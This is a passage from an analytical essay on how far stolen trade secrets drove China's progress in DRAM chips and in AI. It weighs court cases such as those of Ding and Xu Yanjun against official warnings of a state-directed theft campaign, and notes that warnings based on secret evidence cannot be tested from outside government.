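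These causes depend on each other, so the credit cannot be fairly divided among them by percentage. Jinhua's factory stalled once it lost its foreign suppliers, and CXMT could not have learned what settings to use from subsidies alone. The time a theft saved is a better measure. If the Korean prosecutors are right, the stolen recipe probably brought CXMT's DRAM forward by several years, which is a large gain for one company in one product. The case is much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, where Chinese companies could buy machines, hire people and learn by trial and error at their own expense.

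No one has shown in court that a secret stolen from an American AI developer went into a leading Chinese model. Ding had not built anything with Google's files. Distillation probably matters more than stolen secrets, and recent delays at Chinese laboratories are slight evidence of that, but whether it is theft is disputed. Chinese developers can also read published research and recruit from a large pool of researchers at home. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. On the public evidence, theft of secrets therefore seems to have contributed less to China's progress in AI than to its progress in memory chips.

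### Warnings and verdicts

Official warnings describe a much larger effort than court cases have shown. In November 2026 The Korea Daily reported that American authorities believed China was mobilising government agencies, private companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and chip technology. The article drew heavily on the Wall Street Journal and named no intelligence document that outsiders could check.

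The article's examples vary in how well they support the claim. It cites a European agency's estimate that China has about 600,000 intelligence and security personnel, but this figure includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Two men arrested for recruiting sources in the US Navy were allegedly working for Chinese intelligence, but not to steal chips or AI. MI5's finding that a China-linked institute had funded British AI research and passed on the results is more relevant, though it is an intelligence assessment, not a verdict. The article also mentions Ding's arrest without saying that a judge had acquitted him of economic espionage in August.

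Court cases have established some state involvement. Xu Yanjun was a Chinese intelligence officer, and Fei Ye and Ming Zhong admitted that they were to share their profits with a Chinese city and province. Courts have convicted many more people of stealing for themselves or for a company. In the chip and AI cases described here, no court has found that the central government in Beijing ordered a theft.

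The warnings could still be right. Intelligence agencies can rely on intercepted messages that they would never show a jury, and the officials who give orders stay in China. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, the IP Commission thought the officers would probably never face trial. But nobody outside government can test a warning based on secret evidence. Officials could make such a warning easier to judge, without exposing their sources, by saying how many cases they had in mind and how the ones that reached court ended.
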